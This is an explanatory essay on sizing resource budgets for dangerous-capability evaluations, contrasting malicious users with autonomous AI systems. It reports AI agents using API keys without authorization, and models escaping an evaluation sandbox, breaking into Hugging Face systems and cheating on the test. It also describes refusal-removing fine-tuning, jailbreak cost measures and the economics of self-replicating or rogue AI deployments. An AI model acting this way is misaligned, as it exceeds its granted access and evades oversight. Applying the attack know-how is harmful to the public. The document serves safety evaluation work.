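# Whose resources count: budgets for malicious users and for AI systems acting on their own

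## Why a claim about what a model cannot do needs a budget

AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to make a pathogen, or running copies of themselves on servers that nobody gave them. When a model fails these tests, its developer can argue that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. That argument depends on how much computing power, money, expertise and time the tests allowed. A person who wants to do harm can add their own resources to the model's, while an AI system acting without human direction has only what it started with and what it can get. Evaluators have to decide whose resources to assume, and their choice can change whether they conclude that the model is capable of the dangerous thing.

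In a harmless example from genetics, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell which of 613 stretches of human DNA were promoters, the regions where a cell begins to read a gene. On the paper's scale, guessing scores about 0 and a perfect answer scores 1. The language model scored −0.030 when it answered directly. The researchers then let it write and run code on one graphics processor (GPU) for 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and gave it the files of DNABERT-2, a specialist model for DNA. DNABERT-2 could not identify promoters without further training, so the language model had to prepare the data, train DNABERT-2 and submit the results. About one run in ten ran out of time. The rest averaged 0.625, compared with 0.746 when the researchers ran DNABERT-2 themselves.

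The language model can recognise promoters fairly well, but only with the GPU and DNABERT-2, which the researchers supplied. An AI system acting alone would first have to obtain a GPU, DNABERT-2's files and suitable training examples, and the experiment did not test whether it could.

### The basic terms

Wiedmann and colleagues distinguish a *model* from an *agent*. A model is the language model alone, with no memory between calls and no means of acting. An agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a model inside software that lets it act repeatedly, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The score of −0.030 is for a model, and the score of 0.625 is for an agent.

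*Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts an existing model to a task, as when the agent trained DNABERT-2 on promoters. *Malicious fine-tuning* aims to remove a model's refusals or make it better at harmful tasks. *Inference compute* is the computing power a model uses to produce output, as opposed to the power used to train it. A model uses more of it when it works through many intermediate steps before answering a maths problem. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to greater use of inference compute.

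*Elicitation* is the prompting, tool-building and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. For instance, they can perform a task themselves, record how they did it, and fine-tune the model on the recordings. But adding resources to a test can also lower the score. In another of Wiedmann and colleagues' tests, the language model alone correctly answered 96.7% of 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy. The researchers then gave agents access to an astronomy model that was weaker than the language model. The agents used it in 99.8% of runs, and their average fell to 68.5%. Anyone who had seen only the agents' result would have underrated the language model by 28 points.

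An *inability claim* is an argument that a model is safe because it cannot carry out a given dangerous task. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lays out the usual steps. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways in which users or AI systems could cause a catastrophe. It then designs safer stand-in tasks that a model would have to be able to do before it could cause a catastrophe in any of those ways. For example, a set of questions about bioweapon development might stand in for making a bioweapon. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, and argues that the red team was about as resourceful as real attackers would be.

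*Indirect capability* is the ability to reach a result by building a tool, or training another model, that can reach it. The promoter experiment is a small case. In a larger one, *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small language model that had not had its final stage of training, one H100 GPU (a data-centre chip) and ten hours to raise the model's score on a chosen test. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised Google's Gemma-3-4B from 0% to 37.3% on a programming test in 9 hours and 20 minutes. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62, and the GPU added between $23 and $28 at the rental prices the researchers assume.

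Agents were still poor at general training. Models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2% across all the tests, while the developers' own finished versions averaged 51.1%. Agents sometimes did better than the developers on narrow targets. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling (writing correct commands for other software), while Google's finished version scored 67%. This comparison favors the agent, which trained the model for one test while Google trained it for general use. It is still the relevant comparison for an inability claim, because someone with a single harmful purpose also needs only one skill. Average scores have since risen. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.23 on the same benchmark for Codex with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39.02 for a multi-agent system that plans its training strategies from the scientific literature.

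### Who chooses, who supplies, who acts

Evaluators describe the harms they worry about in *threat models*. In a *misuse threat model*, a human adversary uses a model and supplies the resources. In an *autonomy threat model*, an AI system acts without human direction and must find its own resources. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, draws a similar line between misuse, where the user is the adversary, and misalignment, where the AI is. It sorts risks by who has bad intent in order to match them with safeguards. To set a budget, an evaluator also needs to know who chooses the goal, who supplies the resources, and who carries out the steps.

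| Case | Goal | Resources | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice asks a chatbot how to carry out an attack | Human | Human | Human |
| A criminal sets an agent to break into a network | Human | Human | AI system |
| An agent on a legitimate job uses credentials that nobody gave it | Human | Human and AI system | AI system |
| An AI system persuades a person to copy its files out of the company | AI system | Human | Both |
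| An AI system rents servers and runs copies of itself there | AI system | AI system | AI system |

The top row is pure misuse and the bottom row is pure autonomy, specifically *autonomous replication and adaptation*, in which an agent obtains resources, copies itself and copes with new obstacles without human help. The rows between them mix answers from both. The criminal's agent, for example, may work for days with nobody watching, which makes it autonomous in the everyday sense, but its budget is the criminal's. Shah and colleagues say that their categories overlap, and mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights (the files of numbers that make up a model). Clymer and colleagues also allow for catastrophes that misuse and autonomous action cause together.

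The agent with borrowed credentials is a real case. Rank and colleagues found that agents sometimes came across API keys, which are passwords for paid online services, and used them without authorization to generate training data. The researchers had given the agents a harmless goal and a budget of a GPU and ten hours, and the agents added to that budget by using the keys.

Something similar happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how the models used a previously unknown vulnerability and then compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. People had supplied the underlying objective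 and the computers, but nobody had asked for the break-in. A misuse threat model doesn't cover this case because there was no malicious user. A pure autonomy threat model also fits badly, because the system neither set its own objective nor started without resources.

"Misuse" and "autonomy" are therefore not exact opposites, because misuse depends on whose goal and resources are involved, while "autonomous" often means only that the system carries out the steps. For budgeting, it helps to classify resources by source. *Supplied resources* are what a human user brings to a model, including expertise and fine-tuning effort. *Starting access* is what an AI system can already use when a scenario begins, such as inference compute, credentials, tools and funds. *Acquired resources* are what the system later obtains by its own actions. The API keys were acquired resources, and the H100 was starting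 access.

### What goes into a budget

A *resource budget* is a stated limit on what an actor may use, and an evaluator claims or denies a capability only within it. CSIS pictures an actor's resources as a ladder with some rungs already in place, among them expertise, money, infrastructure, materials, personnel and authority; a model may add some of the missing ones. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) asks for stated assumptions about tools, skills, resources and the level of the attacker. The kinds of resource that recur are these:

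- Compute: the chips and data centres for training and running models. Ten hours on one GPU was enough for a narrow skill in PostTrainBench, while developers spend thousands of GPU hours on finishing a model for general use.
- Data: training examples, and also the files of existing models. Without DNABERT-2 the promoter agents would have had a far harder job.
- Money, which buys most of the rest.
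- Labour: people to do the work that a model cannot do or does badly.
- Skill: knowing which approach to take and how to recover when it fails.
- Physical and legal access: laboratories, materials, accounts, permits, official authority. CSIS gives the example of a model that can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges.
- Time. In the Gemma run, Claude Opus 4.5 first set up training on 203,178 examples, hit a time limit with the job well under half done, and started again with 20,000.

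More of one of these resources does not always make up for less of another. Wiedmann and colleagues varied how much they told their agents, from only the task to a full recipe, and on the promoter task this had more than ten times the effect of varying the time. For the small and medium language models, extra minutes produced more finished runs but lower scores. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, however, time mattered more than information. A budget that lists only hours and dollars can leave out the resource that most affects the result.

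A claim that a model cannot do a task is false for almost any model that has unlimited resources and can use them to hire experts or commission a better model. The claim is true for every model if no resources are allowed, because a model can't produce anything without a computer to run on.

Published claims about what a model cannot do tend to leave the resource limit vague or omit it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the sample claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". Taken literally, "modified" covers any amount of further training on any data, and it is hard to see what test could support that. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, so its motives don't matter, but the claim doesn't specify its resources.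 Clymer and colleagues come closer to setting a budget. Their claim covers any setting the system could realistically be in, including unmonitored servers and "substantial computation resources", but "realistically" and "substantial" are too vague to serve as a budget. For malicious humans, they do in effect ask for one, since the red team has to work out who the attackers might be and what resources they are likely to have.

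Definitions of "capability" differ in the conditions they assume. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do "in specific conditions". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines them as what a system can do under ideal conditions, and uses "affordances" for the resources in its surroundings and "permissions" for what it is authorized to do. A system with no GPU and no bank account might have a capability by the Playbook's definition but not by Bengio and colleagues'. Either definition works if the evaluator writes down the conditions.

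### What follows from using the wrong budget

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a paid cloud account, a fine-tuned model and expert instructions, and the agent succeeds. This is good evidence about a user who has those resources, but it overstates what the system could do alone, because the agent did not have to get them itself. A human customer can pass a cloud provider's identity check once and hand over the login. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass such checks. Newer systems may do better, but a test that starts with an open account cannot show whether they do.

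The opposite mistake is to test a system using only its own resources and then draw conclusions about what a funded adversary could do with it. Before any training, the four small models in PostTrainBench averaged 1.5% on function calling. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported that the models could not do the task, which would have been wrong for anyone with an agent and about $30 of GPU time. The 89% came from a good run, as the same agent averaged only 30.8% on that test across the four models, with a very wide spread. But an adversary with money can pay for more runs and keep the best one. Shah and colleagues point out that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the evaluators do, so they compensate by giving their own red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

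One recent result could lead to both mistakes. CSIS reports that in August 2026 researchers used AI models of genomes to generate thousands of candidate designs for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 were viable. The work took expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. CSIS concludes that the result is weak evidence that a rogue agent or a malicious novice will soon be able to make bioweapons, since neither has these resources. A well-resourced laboratory or a technically capable insider already has them, and CSIS thinks that AI may make such actors more capable.

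A model that fails with a rich user's compute, data and expert help will usually fail with less, so a cautious evaluator might always test with the larger budget. But it is hard to know whether the user or the AI system has the larger budget. A novice with a laptop has fewer resources than many agents start with, and the models that reached Hugging Face's systems gained access that their evaluators had not included in the budget.

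## What a malicious user supplies, how to size it, and what it buys

To size a malicious user's budget, an evaluator first picks an actor, such as a novice, a funded group or a state. The evaluator lists what that actor already has and turns the list into limits on GPU-hours, money, expertise and time. Testers may then use resources up to those limits to get the dangerous result out of the model. They should report how performance changed with spending, because a single score at the limit doesn't show whether most of the improvement came from the first hundred dollars or the last million.

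### Choosing the actor

For the first two steps, evaluators can borrow from work on a related problem, the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, sorts attacking operations into five tiers, OC1 to OC5, based on their funding, expertise, workforce size, infrastructure and existing access to the target. Each tier includes everything available to the tiers below it. OC5 covers the priority operations of the most capable states. Such an operation can have the equivalent of about 1,000 specialists working on it for years, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art. It can also have a budget of up to $1 billion, and infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades.

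These tiers describe people who want to steal a model, so RAND's estimates of which break-ins are feasible don't carry over to misuse, but its warnings about budgets do. A state that keeps a stock of tools for taking over computers through the Chrome browser can reuse them, so its next attack costs far less than buying or developing a new tool. An analyst who estimates that such a tool costs $500,000 could therefore be wrong to rule out anyone who would not spend that much on one attack. RAND also points out that its scores apply to a single operation, and the chance that at least one group succeeds is higher if many groups of the same kind try.

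Putting every attacker on one scale can overstate what any one of them can do. RAND's third tier includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, and its score for each method of attack reflects whichever of them would be best at it, though no real member of the tier has to be that good at every method. The mismatch could be worse for biological misuse, since a virologist may have a laboratory but no GPUs, and a criminal group may have GPUs but no laboratory. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five tiers to the theft of research know-how, so they can be used beyond their original purpose, but a misuse evaluator would do better to set each resource separately.

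Two studies of misuse come close to doing that. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a real laboratory. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled and well-funded adversary when OpenAI was deciding whether to release a model. The table compares the budgets in these studies with the top tier for weight theft.

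| Resource | Novice | Funded technical group | Leading state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and money | Chatbots from three leading companies, on a supplied laptop | GPU time worth seven figures in dollars | Up to $1 billion for one operation |
| Data | The open internet | Able to collect specialist training data | State resources |
| Skill | Little or no laboratory experience | Machine-learning expertise, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch | About 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge |
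| Access | An equipped laboratory with materials | The model's weights and strong training infrastructure | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | No limit given | Years |

### OpenAI's test of a funded group

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download its weights. After such a release, the developer has no real way to stop misuse. Developers of open-weight models had tended to report how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that an attacker can train the refusals away, so these tests don't cover the version an attacker would use. Before the release, they did this training themselves with the methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

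The assumed adversary could do a lot of extra training on OpenAI's model but could not build one as good from scratch. This upper limit makes sense because a group that could build one would not need OpenAI's.

The researchers tried two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. The first only removed refusals. It used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and the training strengthens those that score highly. Answers scored highly if they complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its abilities on general benchmarks. The second kind aimed to make the model better at biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the researchers trained it on specialist questions while it used a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, puzzles in which the player must break into a practice system and find a hidden string.

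The training improved scores on many biology tests. On one that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0 because it refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model stayed below the experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data to address that weakness.

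OpenAI mainly compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on an in-house test of tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that written instructions leave out) and lower on the other three in-house tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two models did about equally well on average.

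The fine-tuned version generally scored highest among open-weight models, though rarely by much. It tied with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly beat DeepSeek R1-0528 on protocol errors. On the long written answers, its differences from all three rivals were within the noise. It had a statistically significant lead on a new test built from protocols that experts had used but that were not online. The original gpt-oss also led on that test. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available to the public, and this contributed to its decision to go ahead.

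The competing models had received no malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. That strengthens the conclusion that the release added little risk. But the comparison doesn't show that the total risk was low. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could reach dangerous levels without any one release standing out.

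In cybersecurity, the same adversary gained much less. Scores on professional-level CTF challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, which require an attacker to chain many steps together, every model scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing found useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time poorly or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent, so a little more training on hacking puzzles did not fix these weaknesses.

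The researchers also tried using more compute when running the model. In *consensus sampling*, several copies of the model answer the same question and the most common answer is used. This didn't improve results on the tacit-knowledge test, the only test for which they report trying it. Repeated attempts at professional CTF challenges did help, but slowly. By extrapolation, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker searching open-source code on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

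The difference probably arises because a CTF player knows at once when an attempt has worked and can discard the failures. A vote among copies offers no such check, and if most copies share a mistake, adding more copies will repeat it. So an evaluator estimating how much extra compute helps an attacker should ask whether the attacker can recognise a correct result.

The study has gaps as an upper limit on what the funded group could do, and the researchers list several of them. They used small training sets and simple agent software, and they did not try restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also plotted the gains in biology against training steps rather than dollars, so a reader can't work out what $10,000 would have bought.

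### What the outside reviewers asked for

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI systems, reviewed the method before the release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what it published. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent, including that OpenAI state its assumptions about low-resource actors' compute, machine-learning expertise and access to data. OpenAI responded by specifying the adversary described above, and METR counts the request as met. But that adversary has a seven-figure compute budget, and the published paper gives no separate budget for a low-resource actor.

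Two more of the urgent requests concerned reporting. METR wanted plots of performance against inference compute, and it wanted OpenAI to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability. Without that separation, the released model's score of 0 on the threat questions would suggest that it didn't know the answers.

METR considers one urgent request only partly met. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore know roughly what the adversary could spend but not what score would have counted as dangerous.

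METR's review was also limited, because METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An adversary who has downloaded the weights has no such deadline.

### What eight GPU-hours buy

A much smaller budget can also make a difference. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives an imagined attacker 8 GPU-hours on H100 chips, priced at less than $36. At that rate, a million dollars would buy more than 220,000 GPU-hours. The researchers tested an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on 36 challenges from InterCode CTF, a set taken from a high-school competition. The agent solved 58% on average in a single attempt. Within the 8 GPU-hours, the researchers raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

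They describe five things that an attacker can change, which they call *degrees of freedom*:

- the number of attempts at each task
- the number of rounds within an attempt, where in each round the agent runs a command and sees the result
- the prompt, which the model itself rewrites after a failure
- the model's weights, through training on its own successful runs
- the workflow, meaning the way the agent plans, splits up the work and uses tools

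The first three require *deployment compute*, used during the attack, and the last two require *adaptation compute*, used beforehand on practice tasks. Wei and colleagues ruled out human hints and help from a stronger model so that any improvement would come from the agent itself, but a real attacker would not have to follow that rule.

The split matters because some targets allow only one attempt. A login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker has to prepare well and hope the first try works. An attacker who has copied a program to their own computer can start afresh on every attempt. Adaptation took a lot of resources, since the attacker has to gather practice tasks and then train and test repeatedly. On a small budget, most of the gain came when the agent could retry.

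Part of the 40% is therefore a matter of how one counts. For targets that allow retries, the researchers use a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an agent has made $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeeded, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all tasks. Suppose that an agent succeeds in 3 runs out of 12. Its chance on one attempt is 25%, but on five attempts it is 84%. The agent is no more skilled than before, yet the attacker is far more likely to get in. For a misuse budget, 84% is the right figure if the target allows five attempts, and 25% is the right one if it allows only one.

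Letting the model rewrite its prompt after each failure beat plain retries and gave the largest improvement. Training the agent on just 33 of its own successful runs also raised its score on tasks it had not practised. Training it for twice as long on the same runs made its attempts more alike, so retrying helped less.

These were school-level puzzles, and the model is now old. Wallace and colleagues got little from extra cybersecurity training on gpt-oss, so a cheap gain on one model does not guarantee one on another. The case for testing retries and longer attempts is stronger, because they cost little and need almost no expertise. Wei and colleagues ask evaluators to keep increasing both until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped. None of the seven earlier cybersecurity evaluations they compare had tried rewriting prompts, self-training or redesigning the workflow.

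In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei pictures these options as a bubble around the model that grows with the attacker's freedom to change things. He suggests the idea could be useful in law, because US negligence law considers whether a risk was foreseeable, and a harmful modification that costs $36 is easier to foresee than one that costs millions.

### Counting what an attack costs

GPU-hours are one of several units for measuring an attacker's effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations that a chip performs. The idea comes from traditional computer security, which rates a system by the work needed to break it. If one model complies with a harmful request at once and another complies only on the tenth attempt, a test that allows ten attempts scores both as failures, but counting FLOPs shows that the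 second took more work to break.

For each model, the researchers measured how much computation an attacker needs before half of a set of harmful requests succeed. On a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), ready-made prompt templates took about 23 trillion operations per request, and an attack that uses the model's internal workings took about 400 trillion. Testing only the second attack would make the model look 17 times as hard to break as it is. The computation needed also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm on one safety-trained model, so an average across all of them can mislead too.

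FLOPs have the advantage of not depending on the chip or on rental prices. But they leave out memory limits and delays, as Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge, and a large FLOP count can make an attack seem harder than it is. The most compute-intensive type of attack in their study took 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. A seventeenfold difference in compute would matter little to anyone who can rent a GPU. The models in the study were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the absolute amounts of compute may not hold for larger ones.

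Training steps are a worse unit. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPU time needed to train a model to answer harmful requests using several methods. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 100 steps of reinforcement learning took 1.67 GPU-hours, while 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning took 1.50. In earlier studies that updated only a small part of the model, 2,000 to 2,500 steps took about 0.4 hours, on older chips. A limit of 500 steps would therefore allow very different amounts of effort depending on the method.

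Each of the attacks that Feng and colleagues ran themselves, on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, took between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours on H200 chips. Other developers spent between 500 and 2,560 GPU-hours teaching a raw model to follow instructions, so an attacker avoids most of the computation by starting from a finished model. The attack figures leave out the attacker's own preparation, which includes assembling harmful questions and finding or building a program to score the answers.

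Budgets in dollars are easier to compare with what an actor has. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran newer models on Cybench, a set of 39 harder CTF challenges, and stopped each attempt once it had cost $2.10. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at an average of $1.16 per solved challenge. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86.4% at an average of $1.45. With a limit of 80 cents per attempt, DeepSeek solved 76.1%. The higher limit made more difference to Claude Opus 4.8, which went from 55.6% to 74.4%, and less to GPT-5.5, which gained less than 3 points.

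More money did not help on every task. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9% on a set of questions about past intrusions, where the agent acts as the defender and searches logs.

Dollars per solved task can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol looked like the cheapest model on Cybench, at 42 cents per solved challenge, because it refused 106 of 117 attempts and refusals cost almost nothing. It solved only 9.4%, but in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, it solved 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the runs. If verification does explain most of the jump, a verified account is worth more to an attacker than any amount of extra compute, and anyone setting a misuse budget should specify whether the actor has one.

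Dollars are probably the best main unit for most misuse budgets, since criminal groups have money to spend rather than a fixed stock of FLOPs. Budgets should also list GPU-hours, because rental prices change. Neither unit measures people's time. Kassianik and colleagues leave out infrastructure and human analysts' time, so their accounts would record nothing for an attacker who has to spend three months learning a technique.

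### Skill and labour

Hong and colleagues tested human users directly. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading language models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off. Participants received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work or told them which materials to choose.

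The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance could produce. With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Participants with language models tended to do better on other measures. On growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant. Participants with language models also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this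 kind by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that they reduce success, to 2.62.

In their conversations with the models, participants could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells. To assemble DNA, they needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, and the models often got these wrong. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Heavier use of the models did not predict success in growing cells, so asking too few questions was probably not why participants failed.

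This result is a reason to be cautious about the biology scores from OpenAI's study. A model can beat experts on written questions while a novice using a model of the same period still can't finish the lab work. Getting good answers out of a model, noticing the bad ones and carrying out the good ones by hand are all skills, and a misuse budget should specify how much of each the actor has.

The trial supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a malicious novice would have to find. But it limited participants to 156 hours, working alone, with no way to ask a friend or hire a technician. A small group with more time might do better, particularly since the language-model group was getting further through the steps when the trial ended. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, which could change the results even for the same novices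 in the same laboratory.

### Whether a worst-case budget exaggerates the risk

Hardly any of a model's users resemble the adversary in OpenAI's study. Most people who might misuse a chatbot can't spend a million dollars on GPU time and don't know how to run reinforcement learning. If a model becomes dangerous only with that kind of money and skill, a warning based on the worst case exaggerates the risk from ordinary users. Wallace and colleagues partly accept this, noting that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

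The usual reply is that only one capable actor has to modify the model and publish it, because everyone else can then download it. People have already done this with the simpler kind of fine-tuning, publishing "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. The publisher doesn't have to be malicious, either. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains a model and then releases it, a case that fell outside OpenAI's threat model.

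The reply is good for open-weight models, but it covers only some of the resources. Someone who downloads a model gets the results of the publisher's compute, data and machine-learning skill, but still needs a laboratory and the practical skill to work in one. In the trial, giving novices models with the safety classifiers switched off didn't measurably raise the number who finished. So in biology the objection still has some force even after a model is published. It is much weaker in cybersecurity, because an attacker can carry out the whole attack on a computer, and a few dollars of extra compute can help.

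The reply also depends on who has the large budget. A state that has spent heavily on a modified model may prefer to keep it private. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies, academics and hobbyists publish far more readily, so their resources may be a better guide to what ordinary users will be able to download.

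With closed models, the developer keeps the weights, so nobody else can publish a modified copy without stealing them. Attackers can still share prompts and agent software, but prompts don't always work on a new target. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attack prompts on one small open model and used them on a different one, about 15% of the harmful requests succeeded, and more computation did little to raise that figure.

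An evaluator of an open-weight model can address both the objection and the reply by setting one budget for modifying the model and another for using the modified version. The first should match the resources of the richest actor who might plausibly publish that version, and the second should match the skill, equipment and time of the people who would download it. Neither study covers both budgets. OpenAI's researchers modified a model heavily and tested it on written questions and simulated networks, while the novices did real laboratory work with models that nobody had retrained for harm. A trial that gave novices a maliciously fine-tuned model would combine the two budgets, though it would carry obvious risks.

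## What an AI system has at the start and what it must obtain

A malicious user brings resources to a model, so an evaluator can describe the user's budget as a set of fixed limits. An AI system acting on its own may gain a lot of resources or run out of them as it operates, so to set its budget, an evaluator has to estimate what it has at the start, what it can get, what it uses, and how long it can continue before someone stops it.

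### The parts of the budget

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a study from METR, break autonomous replication and adaptation into four abilities. The system makes money. It uses money or other resources to get more computing power. It installs its own weights and *scaffolding* (the software that turns a model into an agent) on new machines, and improves them. It also recognises when a plan is failing and tries another. A budget for such a system has five parts:

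- Starting access, which is all that the system has on the first day.
- Income. The system can earn money through freelance work, receive money or logins from people, or take things through fraud and theft.
- Running costs, mainly inference compute.
- Conversion, which means turning money or access into working compute. A full bitcoin wallet doesn't run a model until a cloud provider accepts the payment and the agent gets its weights working on the rented machine.
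- Time before someone intervenes, for example when a cloud provider closes the account or a security team notices odd traffic.

If $R_t$ stands for the system's resources on day $t$, $I_t$ for its income that day and $C_t$ for its running costs, then

$$R_{t+1} = R_t + I_t - C_t$$

Valuing everything in dollars is a simplification, because some resources are not for sale. But the equation shows why the starting sum is often the least important number. Rank and colleagues assumed GPU prices that come to about $2.50 to $3 an hour for one H100, so a model that needs eight H100s would cost roughly $500 a day to run. A model with $50,000 and no income could run for about 100 days, while one with $1,000 and an income of $550 a day could run indefinitely if the first payment arrived within two days.

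If the system can also use its surplus to run another copy that earns more than it costs, the surplus grows. At 10% growth a week, a system that starts with ten times as much money is only 24 weeks ahead. This growth would eventually slow, because freelance work is limited and more copies leave more traces for investigators to find.

The amount of money a system starts with matters when it is very small, because a system that can't afford a machine large enough for its weights can't earn anything. It also matters when people intervene quickly. A system that is shut down in its first week doesn't benefit from profits it would have started making in its second month.

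### Outside the developer and inside it

Kinniment and colleagues assume that the system already has the model's weights, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if the weights had leaked. Their list of four abilities therefore leaves out stealing the weights from the developer. This assumption gives the outside system a large advantage, but it must still pay for its own inference, open its own accounts and find its own customers. It could avoid hosting its weights by keeping only the scaffolding on a cheap server and paying the developer for each call to the model, but then the developer could cut it off by closing one account.

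An agent that a company deploys on its own systems already runs on compute the company pays for. It may also hold credentials that an outside user could not buy, such as those for reading unreleased code or starting jobs on the cluster that trains the next model.

| Part of the budget | Outside the developer | Inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at the start | What a small sum can rent | Company servers, within the agent's permissions |
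| Credentials | Accounts that the system opens or steals | Logins for internal code, data and computing jobs |
| Running costs | The system pays | The company pays |
| Conversion | Identity checks, payment, installing the weights | Starting a job that resembles normal work |
| Main limit | Income | Time before someone notices |

An AI system inside the company does not need income to keep running, but it can lose almost everything at once if the company revokes its access before it has moved anything elsewhere. An outside system whose income falls slightly short of its costs runs out of money more gradually. A test that gives an agent some cash and an empty server therefore provides little evidence about an agent inside the company, however much cash the evaluators add.

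METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored agents. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to rise substantially in the following months.

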